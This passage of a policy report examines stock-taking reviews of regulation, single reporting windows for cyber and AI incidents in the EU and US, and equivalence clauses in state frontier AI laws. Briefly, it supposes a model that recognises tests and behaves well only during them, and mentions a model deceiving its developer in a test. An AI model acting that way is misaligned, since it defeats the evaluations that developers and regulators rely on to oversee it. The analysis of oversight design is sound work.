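| Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Their own tests, with access the developer arranges | Mostly yes |
| Federal testing before release | The government's own tests, if the developer agrees | Mostly yes |
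| Whistleblowers | What staff saw | Yes |
| Organisations harmed by a model | Their own logs | Yes |

Suppose a developer's tests miss 20 of 100 dangerous faults. If three state offices each read a summary of those tests, the same 20 faults remain, because the summary cannot include faults the tests did not find. If an outside evaluator who misses 30% of faults then runs separate tests, about six remain. The offices might notice that a summary is vague or contradicts an earlier one, and having to write it may make the developer test more carefully. But three offices reading the same summary would detect roughly as many unknown faults as one office would.

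Even the checks in the lower half of the table may miss the same problems if evaluators use the same public tests. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could also fool the developer, the evaluators and the government. Using different methods should therefore catch more problems. For example, one evaluator could attack the model, another could study its internal workings, and a third could examine logs of how staff and customers use it.

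In the Hugging Face hack of 2026, the main discoveries were made by the victim and by outside investigators who could examine OpenAI's records, rather than by a regulator reading a document. Incident reports from victims are therefore worth keeping even when a developer must report the same event.

Independence also matters when authorities decide what to do. California's attorney general is investigating the hack, although the state's emergency office did not think it needed to be reported. The two offices had much the same public facts but different powers, rather like the aviation authorities in March 2019. If there had been only one office, a single decision not to act could have ended the matter. A federal law that displaced state enforcement would remove some of these second opinions, even if it kept every testing requirement.

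The EU has reduced the number of supervisors by making the AI Office solely responsible for most chatbots that a company builds on its own model. Few extra breaches will go undetected if the national authorities would only have read the same file, and one well-staffed office can hire experts that 27 small ones cannot afford. But the AI Office may overlook something or hesitate to reopen its own earlier judgment. After the Lakanal House fire, the coroner warned about fire guidance but could not force the responsible government department to complete a review. A national authority that suspects a breach cannot force the AI Office to act either, but it will get an answer within four months.

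## Reviewing the rules already in force

Merging regulators changes who enforces the rules but usually not the rules themselves. A stock-taking reviews existing rules to find those that are outdated, duplicated or ineffective. Governments have tried several versions since 2000, and most have measured what rules cost companies far more carefully than what the rules prevented.

### How a stock-taking works

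Reviewers first list every rule on a subject, including guidance that companies treat as compulsory. They record each rule's purpose, then gather evidence of its costs and results. They only then decide whether to keep, merge, amend or repeal each rule.

Suppose a city reviews its rules for 1,000 lifts. One law requires a yearly inspection by an engineer, and an older law requires another by the building's insurer. Both inspections are meant to find worn cables, and each costs £200, so repealing the older law would save £200,000 a year. If the insurers' inspectors find 12 dangerous faults a year that the engineers missed, repeal would save about £17,000 for each fault left undetected. If they have found nothing extra in ten years, the case for repeal is strong. Reviewers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing only the purposes of the two laws.

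Governments often don't check what their rules have achieved. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation* recommends that reviews be permanent, cover all rules and assess actual outcomes. It treats all regulations as experiments, some of which fail. It also suggests that governments hesitate to review a rule because they may find that it did not solve the problem it was meant to fix. In 2021 the OECD found that its members still lagged in evaluating existing rules and had made very slow progress since 2014.

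The European Commission calls its review of a group of related laws a fitness check. Officials ask whether the laws work, cost more than they need to, are still relevant, fit together, and do the job better than national laws would. A fitness check can lead to more regulation. One on consumer law led to the Digital Fairness Act, proposed in November 2026, which would, among other things, limit some AI chatbot interactions. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that national consumer authorities had found the old law too unclear to act on.

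The Commission has also paid for studies that add up what all EU law costs one industry. A 2016 study of the chemical industry put the cost at about €9.5 billion a year, or 12% of the industry's value added. Much of that money went on cutting emissions and protecting workers, which are substantive costs. The study did not cover the benefits to health and the environment, so the Commission ordered separate research on those.

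### Counting rules and trading them

British Columbia, Canada, took a simpler approach. In 2001 its new government promised to cut regulation by a third within three years. Officials counted every step that laws, regulations and official forms required of people and businesses, and found about 330,000. By 2004 they had removed 37% of them, and the province then promised not to let the total rise.

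A count like this is easy to make and hard to dispute, and it gave ministers a number they could be held accountable for. But it doesn't measure the hours people spend complying or the harm the rules prevent, and it would be the same whether inspectors visited every mine each month or never. In 2014 a dam holding mine waste collapsed at the province's Mount Polley mine. Investigators traced the failure to a weak layer of ground that the designers had missed, and nobody linked it to a deleted requirement. But in 2016 the auditor general found that the province's inspection and enforcement of mining rules were too weak to protect it from serious environmental damage.

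Offsetting rules apply when a government adopts a new rule. From January 2011, a British department that wanted a rule costing business £10 million a year had to remove rules costing the same. This "one in, one out" policy became "one in, two out" in 2013 and "one in, three out" in 2016. Officials offset estimated costs, not numbers of rules. The government reported that by 2015 it had cut the yearly cost to business by £2.2 billion. That total left out some rules, including most EU law. The government also excluded a large rise in the minimum wage from the target that followed.

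The British Parliament scrapped the successor target in 2023. The Social Market Foundation's *Reducing the burden of government regulation* (2023), a think-tank report published that March, criticized in its foreword a "recent track record of larding on extra red tape costs". Britain has since adopted a new target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25%. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Ties Small-Business Reforms to 25% Administrative Cost Goal* (2026), the government plans to advance 14 of 15 proposals from a small-business taskforce and says the reforms should preserve core protections.

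In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 13771 of January 2017 told agencies to remove two rules for each new one and capped the total cost of new rules. For the first fiscal year, the White House reported 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones, a ratio of 22 to 1. The ratio compares unlike things because it counts only significant new rules as additions but any change that saved money as a removal. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 required ten removals for each new rule, and the White House reported a ratio of 129 to 1 for fiscal 2025.

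| Scheme | What officials counted | Result the government reported |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2001–2004 | Required steps | 37% fewer |
| EU burden reduction programme, 2007–2012 | Administrative cost | €30.8 billion a year, or 25% |
| UK one-in-one-out and one-in-two-out, 2011–2015 | Estimated net cost to business | £2.2 billion a year |
| US Order 13771, 2017–2021 | Actions, and cost to society | Nearly $200 billion in total |
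| US Order 14192, fiscal year 2025 | Same | About $212 billion in total |

The American totals add up savings over many future years, so they are not comparable with the yearly British and European figures. All the results in the table come from the governments that ran the schemes.

Outside assessments are less favourable. *One‑In, X‑Out*, an OECD working paper that compares offsetting schemes in several countries, finds many unresolved methodological problems. It advises governments to decide first how they will calculate costs, to have someone check the quality of the figures, and to use offsetting only alongside other tools. *Understanding Regulatory Innovation* (2017) is more critical. It attributes the requirement to remove old rules to symbolic politics and finds that centrist and conservative parties seem more likely to adopt the requirement, although the sample of countries is small.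 It also concludes that governments could probably get the same economic results at a lower cost to society without the requirement.

No published evaluation of the schemes in British Columbia, Britain or the United States seems to have tracked injuries or deaths after officials removed rules. The Grenfell Tower inquiry's criticism of the campaign against red tape comes closest, but it describes one department and one disaster. Repeals of single rules provide better evidence. In the late 1970s about half the American states stopped requiring every motorcyclist to wear a helmet. A 1991 research review by the Government Accountability Office found that death rates were 20% to 40% lower where the law covered all riders. Researchers could measure this difference because motorcycle deaths are common and police record them.

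### What a cost target rewards

Suppose a ministry must cut €10 million from the yearly cost of its rules. It can drop a form that nobody reads or a test of emergency stops that prevents €60 million worth of injuries. Each costs companies €10 million, so dropping either one would meet the target. But dropping the form would make society €10 million better off, while dropping the test would make it €50 million worse off.

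Officials may even find the test easier to drop than the form. Somebody in the ministry probably asked for the form and will defend it, while the workers the test would save do not know who they are. Judging a review by the number of rules it removes protects cheap safeguards even less, because removing ten one-line requirements that cost almost nothing earns ten times the credit of removing one very expensive form.

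The target also affects new rules. If a proposed rule would cost €10 million and prevent €50 million of harm, and the least useful existing rule costs €10 million and prevents €15 million, replacing the existing rule with the new one still leaves society €35 million better off. The greater danger is that the ministry finds nothing it can repeal and shelves the proposal, losing the whole €40 million gain.

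Defenders of a cap have good answers to some of these criticisms. Officials know which of their rules are useless but have little reason to look for them, and a cap gives them a reason. The OECD's finding that reviews have progressed slowly supports this argument. A cap can also work alongside other checks. A separate order still required American agencies to weigh the benefits of their largest rules, including when they repealed them, though many small changes did not receive that analysis.

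Another defence is that costs are easier to estimate than benefits, which agencies may inflate. But cost forecasts can also be badly wrong. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a market-oriented research centre, compares forecasts with companies' own figures for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission forecast a total cost of €21 million to €28 million for all the companies covered. Meta alone reported close to 600,000 engineering hours, or about €60 million at €100 an hour. Companies have a reason to report high numbers, but they would have to be exaggerating greatly for the forecast to be right.

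A cap therefore seems a reasonable way to make officials review their rules but a poor way to choose which ones to repeal. The EU's present programme has the same weakness. It aims to cut administrative costs by 25%, or about €37.5 billion a year from a base that ICLE gives as roughly €150 billion. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) puts the savings from its simplification proposals, including 12 omnibus packages, at €22.3 billion a year once they fully apply, about 60% of the target.

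These are savings in administrative cost only, yet some of the proposals change people's rights. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that savings of less than €12 billion, an earlier Commission figure equal to about 0.07% of the EU's economy, cannot justify weakening data protection. The newer figure would still be only about 0.13%. The size of the saving cannot settle the argument, though, because its worth also depends on whether people lose a protection they need.

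### The EU's digital fitness check

The European Commission launched its Digital Fitness Check on 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed the digital omnibus packages. The omnibuses would change particular laws, while the fitness check is meant to examine the combined effect of all the digital laws. According to the Commission's description, reproduced in *Digital egnethetskontroll* on the Norwegian EU law tracker Europalov, the check covers how the rules interact, their cumulative impact on businesses, and how well they support competitiveness, values and fundamental rights.

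The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) sets out a two-step review. Officials first map how digital law covers Europe's strategic industries and how the combined rules affect their competitiveness. They then look more closely at what the EU could align, including definitions, legal concepts and the way supervisors work together. The Commission had already made a smaller comparison, between the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and about fifty other texts, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views on how to further streamline its digital legislative* (2025).

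Reviewing the rules industry by industry should take far less time than comparing every law with every other. Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, reports that there are more than 100 digital laws and over 270 regulators. A hundred laws make 4,950 pairs to compare, but a review for makers of medical software needs to cover only the laws that apply to them. This approach may miss people who belong to no industry, such as a job applicant whom an AI tool has rejected.

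The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions, more than 60% of them from industry. Companies wanted common definitions, a clear order of precedence between laws and impact assessments they could reuse. Some asked for a halt to new digital laws. Consumer organisations and some public bodies blamed poor enforcement more than the laws. Liberties (2026), a network of European civil liberties groups, said that fundamental rights are not "red tape" and wanted authorities to enforce existing law before anyone changed it.

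Submissions like these are good evidence of where rules overlap, because compliance departments notice when two laws define a term differently, but they are poor evidence of what the rules prevent. A company can report how many hours it spent on a bias check, but the people the check protected have no harm to report. If the Commission relies mainly on submissions, it will repeat the chemical industry's cost study without the companion study of benefits.

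The Commission is analysing the replies and, according to Pliauškaitė, should publish its conclusions in the first quarter of 2027. Duball reports that the European Parliament has not agreed its position on the omnibus on data and incident reporting, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will not have started by then. The Commission will therefore be judging the combined effect of laws that legislators are still amending or that do not yet apply.

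Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, told a conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections". To check this, the Commission would need a record of what each duty protected before the change.

### What to record for each AI duty

California, New York and Illinois require quarterly summaries, which a review could record as follows, using the earlier estimates of the hours they take.

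| Entry | Quarterly summary of internal-use risk |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make developers assess models that outsiders cannot see, and warn the state |
| Who must comply | Large frontier developers |
| Administrative cost | 152 hours a year per company: 120 to write, 32 to file in two further states |
| Substantive cost | The risk assessments behind the summary |
| What companies would do anyway | Some already write a similar paper for their board |
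| Overlap | Three offices receive nearly the same text |
| Use by the authority | Questions asked, warnings issued, investigations opened |
| Faults found | Risks that the company found by writing the summary, or officials by reading it |
| Loss if repealed | Risks that no other duty would reveal |
| Other ways to get the same result | A visit by an outside evaluator, or a notice only when the risk changes |

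Reviewers could estimate the costs and describe the overlap today, which is enough to justify a shared filing. It would save each company up to 32 hours a year and lose almost no information. Justifying repeal of the duty would take more evidence, because nobody outside the companies and the state offices knows whether a summary has ever revealed a risk.

The entry on what companies would do anyway matters because a company that no longer has to report an assessment may stop doing it. Reviewers should ask for the assessments a company did before the law applied, which are better evidence than a manager's assurance that the assessments would continue.

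### Judging rules that are too new to have results

AI rules are too recent, and the worst harms too rare, for reviewers to learn much from harm statistics. Even the absence of smaller discoveries is weak evidence. If ten companies file quarterly summaries for two years, officials will have read 80 different texts. Suppose none of them reveals a serious problem. If each summary had a 3.7% chance of revealing one, and the chances were independent, officials would still see none about one time in twenty:

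0.963^80 ≈ 0.05

A duty that would normally expose about three serious problems in two years could therefore expose none in that time, so repealing it on that evidence would be a guess.

Evaluators also have no official forecast to compare with the actual costs and benefits of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. ICLE notes that legislators added these rules late in the process, without the impact assessment that accompanied the original proposal. The Commission plans to evaluate the whole Act in 2029, but by the end of 2028 the duties on hiring software will have applied for 13 months, and those on AI in products for only five.

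Reviewers could gather other evidence sooner by planting known weaknesses in a test model and seeing which of the required checks find them. If an outside evaluator found 35 of 50 planted weaknesses and the developer's own tests found 30, with 25 in common, the evaluator would have found ten that the developer missed. This would directly measure whether the second check duplicated the first, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

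Because the AI Act exempts older systems, researchers could also compare hiring tools launched just before the high-risk duties begin with those launched just after. They could test both groups for bias and compare complaints about them. Companies choose their launch dates, so those that rushed to beat the deadline may have had weaker products to begin with, but the comparison would cost little and regulators could plan it now.

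The technology also changes while reviewers collect evidence. Records of an AI system's actions may contain nothing useful when the system is a chatbot that only answers questions, but they may be the main evidence when an agent that can use a company's computers causes harm. A 2027 review based on chatbots could remove the duty to keep these records just as agents made it valuable. Reviewers of AI rules should therefore record which kinds of system their evidence came from, and reopen the decision when companies start to use very different ones. The US government's review of state AI laws, which looks mainly for laws that burden companies, would also be more useful with that information.

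## Single windows and reporting once

A single window is one place where an organisation files information once for several authorities. A shared filing for the three American states' quarterly summaries would be a small example. Traders have used single windows at customs for decades, and the EU has spent the past year arguing over one for security incidents. How much work a single window saves depends on what the authorities agree to share.

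### Portal, form, definitions, decisions

With a complete single window, an organisation fills in a common form that contains every field any of the authorities needs, and submits it once. Software or an official then sends each part to the authority entitled to see it. The authorities reply through the same channel with a case number, a question or a warning, so the organisation knows who has its report.

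Many schemes called single windows do much less than this. Some only put several old forms behind one login.

| What the authorities share | Cost it removes | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A portal | Separate accounts and submissions | Writing each text |
| A form | Rewriting the same facts | Deciding whether each law requires a report |
| Definitions and deadlines | Separate legal judgments | Answering each authority's questions |
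| Decisions | Parallel investigations and contradictory orders | One investigation |

Suppose an incident concerns four authorities. For each one, a company spends 1 hour on the submission, 4 hours adapting the text, 10 hours on legal work to determine whether it has to report, and 15 hours answering questions afterwards, for a total of 120 hours. A shared portal saves 3 hours, a shared form another 12, shared definitions another 30, and a shared decision another 45. That leaves 30 hours, the same as one authority would have required. The hours are invented, but the pattern fits Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's finding that inconsistency between American agencies hurt companies more than redundancy did.

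Only the first two kinds of sharing are harmless almost by definition, since each authority still gets its report and makes its own decision. Shared definitions can lower protection if legislators choose the weakest one, and shared decisions remove a second review that sometimes catches mistakes.

The three American frontier laws already share most of their definitions and their form, but each has its own place to send reports. A single portal would therefore come close to unifying reporting under these laws, though their deadlines would still differ. In Europe, the Commission proposed a single portal for laws that still define incidents differently, so it would be only a first step toward unified reporting.

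### Evidence from trade and business registration

Economists have evaluated single windows and one-stop shops in other fields fairly well. Jerónimo Carballo and colleagues (2016), in *The Border Labyrinth*, studied Costa Rica, where some exports need permits from bodies other than customs. The government moved these permits onto an electronic single window in stages, so the researchers could use records from 2007 to 2013 to compare exports whose permits had moved with exports whose permits had not. After the change, more firms exported, and the average firm exported more.

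Miriam Bruhn's *License to Sell* (2011) used a similar design in Mexico, where municipalities opened one-stop shops for business registration at different times. The reform cut the average registration time from about 30 days to under two. The number of registered businesses in the eligible industries rose by 5%, wage employment rose by 2.2%, and prices fell by 0.6%. Portugal's one-stop shops let people start a company at one desk in about an hour. Lee Branstetter and colleagues' *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (2014) compared counties that got the service earlier with those that got it later and found that it increased start-ups by about 17%.

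| Reform | What researchers compared | Main result | Safety outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, trade window | Exports moved to the system at different times | More exporters, larger exports | None measured |
| Mexico, business registration | Municipalities that joined at different times | 5% more registered businesses | None measured |
| Portugal, business registration | Counties that joined at different times | About 17% more start-ups | None measured |

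These are good studies of cost, and they show that cutting the number of offices people must deal with can change what they do. But the Costa Rican study counted exports but not diseased plants or unsafe food. Mexico limited the quick procedure to industries that officials considered low-risk, so we don't know what would have happened if chemical factories had been allowed to use it.

In Mexico, people who already ran unregistered businesses were no more likely to register after the reform, and the growth in registrations came from former employees who opened new businesses. Similarly, a shorter form may do little to persuade companies to report incidents they hide for fear of a fine. In Portugal, the additional firms were mostly small and in low-technology industries, and they were less likely to survive their first two years. If easier reporting works the same way, the extra reports will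 mostly describe minor incidents, and the authorities will need a way to sort them. Both are analogies, and a study of incident reporting could easily find something else.

### One lead authority for data protection

The GDPR's one-stop-shop, in force since May 2018, goes further than a single window because authorities also share decisions. A company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment. That lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute.

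Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for a large share of the most important cases. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The commission disputed that account, but it did have a backlog. Although companies gained a single supervisor, a person in Spain with a complaint about one of them had to wait for the Irish commission to deal with it.

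The other authorities' right to object had a large effect in the case of the messaging service WhatsApp. The Irish commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but several authorities objected and the Board told the commission to reassess. The fine announced in September 2021 was €225 million. Without the right to object, the decision would have come sooner, but the Board would have considered it wrong.

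The EU has since tried to fix the delays with deadlines. A regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from 2027, gives lead authorities 15 months for a typical cross-border case and up to a year more for complex ones. Most chatbots built on a company's own model also fall under a single authority, the AI Office, though other authorities have no formal right to object. A staff shortage there could cause the same queue.

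The evidence on the one-stop-shop consists mostly of case counts and individual disputes. Nobody seems to have measured whether having one lead authority made people's data safer or less safe.

### The EU's proposal for incidents

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single-entry point for incident reports, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the principle as "report once, share many". A company would file through one interface, and the system would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the rules on electronic identification and the directive on the resilience of critical entities, with electricity and aviation rules to follow. It would not change the reporting duties or the authorities'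 powers.

The AI Act is not on the list of laws whose reports go through the portal. Luxembourg asked the other governments to add it, according to the national comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Luxembourg's NIS2 regulator is also an AI market surveillance authority, so it would otherwise receive some reports through the portal and others outside it. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE made the same request in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026).

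One probable reason for the omission is that AI Act incidents include injuries and violations of fundamental rights as well as break-ins, so they fit poorly on a cybersecurity form. Cost is a less likely reason. In slides from another document titled *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Commission officials estimated that ENISA would need €6 million to build the system and eight staff to maintain it, plus about €500,000 for each further law.

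In the invented break-in at the online marketplace, the portal alone would have cut the number of reports only from six to five. The marketplace could have filed Thursday's NIS2 notification and GDPR notice together, but its early warning two days before would still have been separate. The software maker would still have filed twice under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the developer would have reported to the AI Office by another route.

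The proposed extension of the GDPR deadline to 96 hours could undo that saving, because the NIS2 deadline would stay at 72 hours and the two reports would no longer be due at the same time. The marketplace could send both within 72 hours, but then it would gain nothing from the extension.

### Why governments objected

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU-level portal, arguing in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) that it would add complexity to systems that already work.

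The six governments' most interesting argument is about trust. National response teams have spent years building relationships with the companies they help, and the governments feared that a distant portal would turn requests for help into filings. They also pointed out that most companies operate in one country or a few, so a system built for cross-border reporting would disrupt the majority without helping them.

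The governments also objected that reporting should remain solely a national responsibility. They warned that one system holding details of the weaknesses of private, public and civil bodies in 27 countries would be a serious risk to national security, and that a breakdown could stop notifications everywhere.

The Commission had already answered some of this in its February slides. ENISA could design the system with no central storage and connect it to existing national platforms, and authorities would keep their direct contact with companies. ENISA would test the system separately for each law before anybody had to use it. These answers weaken the security objection considerably, although they describe options that engineers had found feasible rather than a finished design.

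CENTR (2026), the association of European country-code domain registries such as those for .de and .fr, preferred national portals for a different reason. Under European rules, companies are mostly supervised in the country where they are established, so a German registry already reports only in Germany. The companies that may have to report in several countries are mainly those based outside the EU. This is a fair point about who benefits, but a weak reason to leave out AI, because most leading frontier developers are based in the United States.

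### The Council's national entry points

The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), from 1 June, records that the Cypriot officials then chairing the talks had replaced the proposed EU portal with national entry points and an information point run by ENISA. By 11 June governments had won more flexibility. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), countries could arrange their entry points to suit their own authorities and need only try to make them work with those of other countries. ENISA would write open-source software that any government could use.

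An agreement planned for the end of June slipped because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council adopted its position on 21 October. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position keeps the national entry points and the EU information point, and provides for more harmonised and cross-border notification.

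A company that reports in only one country saves as much with a good national entry point as with an EU one. In the marketplace example, the count would still be five if the country sent NIS2 and GDPR reports through the same point. But under the Council's version, a company that must report the same incident in six countries could have to make six submissions.

Building 27 systems will probably also cost more than building one. The Commission, which wanted a single portal, estimated in its slides that a national platform covering only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million and need two to four staff to maintain it. If every country built one, the total would be roughly €4 million to €40 million and 54 to 108 staff. Some countries already have platforms, and the open-source software should lower the cost for the rest. Luxembourg has built a platform called SERIMA that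 can handle several regulators and laws at once.

### Industry's complaint

Companies generally welcomed the portal but thought it did too little. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that simplification "cannot stop at the portal" and asked for one template and aligned deadlines. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports much the same view from financial firms. Kennedys confirms the complaint for NIS2, since the proposal changes only how companies submit reports and leaves the definition of a significant incident and the duty to notify as they are.

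Like industry, the six governments that opposed the portal wanted harmonisation to come first. Their paper says that a portal without harmonised deadlines, templates and definitions would simplify nothing. But their proposed legal text would have created only an information website and left every reporting law unchanged. In June, the drafters also weakened the Council's article on harmonisation by replacing a "unified approach" with "further harmonisation".

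Regulators have made more progress on a common form than on common definitions. On 26 May 2026 a group made up of national governments, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for NIS2 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The Commission plans to make them mandatory, as Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* explains. The June draft would also create a common template for data breaches. A company could then write each kind of report once for all 27 countries, which would save work no matter who runs the portal.

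The European Parliament has not settled its position, and talks with the Council cannot begin until it does. In July CENTR thought Parliament leaned towards the EU-level portal. In December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The Commission's plan gave ENISA 18 months to build the system after the law takes effect, so even with a quick agreement in 2027, the EU portal would not be ready before the second half of 2028.

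### The Cyber Resilience Act's platform

A smaller version of the EU portal already exists. ENISA opened the Single Reporting Platform for the Cyber Resilience Act on 11 September 2026, the day the law's reporting duties began. In *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, Markovic (2026) explains that a manufacturer files one notification and chooses a national response team as coordinator, generally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team forwards the notification to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale, and ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time.

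This covers all four steps fairly well, because one law governs everything, with one definition of what to report. The weak point is routing. A manufacturer that picks the wrong coordinator may have its notification invalidated and have to file again, and it could lose hours when the first deadline is a day away. Luxembourg's regulators, drawing on their experience with SERIMA, had warned the Council that any portal needs a procedure for reports that reach the wrong authority. It would be safer for the platform to accept the report, start handling it and let officials pass it on.

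ENISA handled identity checks more sensibly by letting a manufacturer's representative file up to 20 notifications before the national team has verified that they represent the company. A firm that first hears of the platform during an attack can therefore still report on time, but somebody could, in principle, file false reports in a company's name for a while.

The first release is otherwise basic. It works only in English and has no interface for other software, so staff type each notification into a web form. Voluntary reporting of threats and near misses will come later. This gap may matter most for safety, because other companies can learn of a danger from a near miss before anyone has been harmed. ENISA has shown that it can deliver such a system on time. It is not yet clear whether flaws get fixed faster, because the platform has been open for less than three months and no evaluation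 seems to be public.

### Reporting to the US government

The United States started with definitions. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), required the Department of Homeland Security to look for overlap in reporting requirements. The department's 2023 report, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, counted 45 federal requirements in force across 22 agencies and seven more proposed. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines, a model form and a study of a single portal.

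The order makes sense, since most of the savings lie in definitions, but the recommendations are not binding. Agencies also collect reports for purposes that no common form can reconcile. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to tell investors publicly about serious incidents, while a security agency usually wants the details kept secret until the flaw is fixed.

CIRCIA also requires companies in critical industries to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2024 CISA proposed a rule that would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. A company would not have to report to CISA if it had already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but only if that agency had signed an agreement with CISA.

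The law set an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, but CISA postponed the rule to May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law. Even when finished, the rule would cover only some AI incidents, because it concerns harm to computer systems and the services that depend on them. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer during a test without breaking into anything, though California might require a report.

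### Faster warnings and a bigger target

None of the evaluations measured safety, so the case that a single window would prevent harm has to rest on reasoning about how it would work. The most convincing argument is that it would allow a shared fault to be spotted sooner. If the same fault made one developer's agents break into nine companies in nine countries within a week, each national team would see one odd intrusion and might treat it as a local problem. Someone who saw all nine reports would notice by the second or third that the same product was responsible, and could warn its developer and the other customers.

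This is also the best reason to include the AI Act. Including it would connect the reports in the marketplace example, though it would not reduce their number, because the developer files only one in Europe anyway. The marketplace knows the address the attack came from, the developer knows what its model was doing, and neither report is much use without the other. In the Hugging Face hack, a shared case number visible to the response team and the AI Office might have helped OpenAI connect the intrusion to its own tests sooner.

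Over time, pooled reports could also show which safeguards fail most often. Serious AI incidents are rare, so a country with two a year will learn little from its own records, but 27 such countries would have 54 a year to compare. This works only if the reports use the same categories, which is another reason to agree on the form and the definitions before building the portal.

Storing reports centrally creates the risk as well as the benefit, because an attacker could get descriptions of unrepaired flaws from across Europe in one break-in. If ENISA stores nothing centrally, as the Commission suggests it could, most of that risk disappears, but probably no one could see all nine reports together. A compromise would be to pool a few fields, such as the product involved, the type of incident and the time, and leave the technical details with the national teams. Analysts could spot the pattern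 from those fields and then ask for the rest.

Breakdowns are easier to deal with. Suppose any portal is out of order 1% of the time. With one EU portal, nobody in Europe can file during those hours. With 27 national portals, at least one is down about 24% of the time if they fail independently:

1 − 0.99^27 ≈ 0.24

But each failure affects only one country, so on average the same 1% of reports are late. A central portal is worse mainly because an attacker could choose when it fails, for example by disabling it just before attacking hospitals in several countries. A backup telephone number and email address would remove most of that risk. The Commission's proposal requires an alternative route for outages, according to the analysis reposted by Conventus Law.

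A shared form could also make lawyers draft even more defensively. A company is less likely to admit that it ignored a security update for months if the response team's form also goes to the data protection authority. Routing by field would prevent this if the form showed, next to each box, which authorities will read the answer.

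## Recognising other regimes or replacing them

With a shared portal, a company still has to comply with every law. Under equivalence, a government accepts compliance with another regime as compliance with its own. Preemption goes further, because federal law overrides state laws and states can no longer enforce them. American legislators are debating both for frontier AI. The choice affects safety more directly than changing the forms does, because preemption can remove duties as well as filings.

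### Equivalence clauses in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois included equivalence clauses in their frontier AI laws before there was any federal rule to recognise. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the three clauses work in nearly the same way. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that wants to rely on it files a declaration with the agency. The developer then meets the state requirement by complying with the federal standard, and violates state law if it breaches that standard.

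Suppose a federal rule required developers to report incidents to Washington within 72 hours, and New York designated that rule. A developer that reported on time would send nothing to New York. New York could fine a developer that reported after a week, even if the federal agency did nothing.

Under California's text, as published on the legal site CounselStack, the federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke a designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The office may designate a rule but does not have to, so developers cannot count on the clause even when an equivalent rule exists.

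California and New York accept federal equivalents only for incident reporting, while Illinois also accepts them for safety frameworks and outside audits. None of these clauses clearly covers the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which made up 12 of the 30 items counted earlier for one developer in a year.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard, and on 1 September 2026 Morrison Foerster still treated designation as a future step. States have little to designate, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law and the executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), the administration finished that framework in early August but declined to publish it. A state office would struggle to certify that an unpublished framework is as strict as the state's own statute.

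An audit standard may come sooner. In early October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead federal AI efforts (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). The force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If it publishes what those auditors must check, Illinois could compare those requirements with its own audit, which starts in 2028.

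### How two governments compared their rules

Financial regulators have used equivalence for longer and have found that the comparison can be hard. After the 2008 crisis, the United States and the EU both required banks to settle many derivatives through clearing houses. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects a deposit, called margin, in case one of them cannot pay. European banks could use American clearing houses on normal terms only if the European Commission found American rules equivalent.

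The main dispute was over margin on exchange-traded contracts. European clearing houses had to collect enough to cover two days of losses and American ones enough for one day, so the American rule looked weaker. But American clearing houses collected margin for each customer separately, whereas European ones could offset one customer's position against another's.

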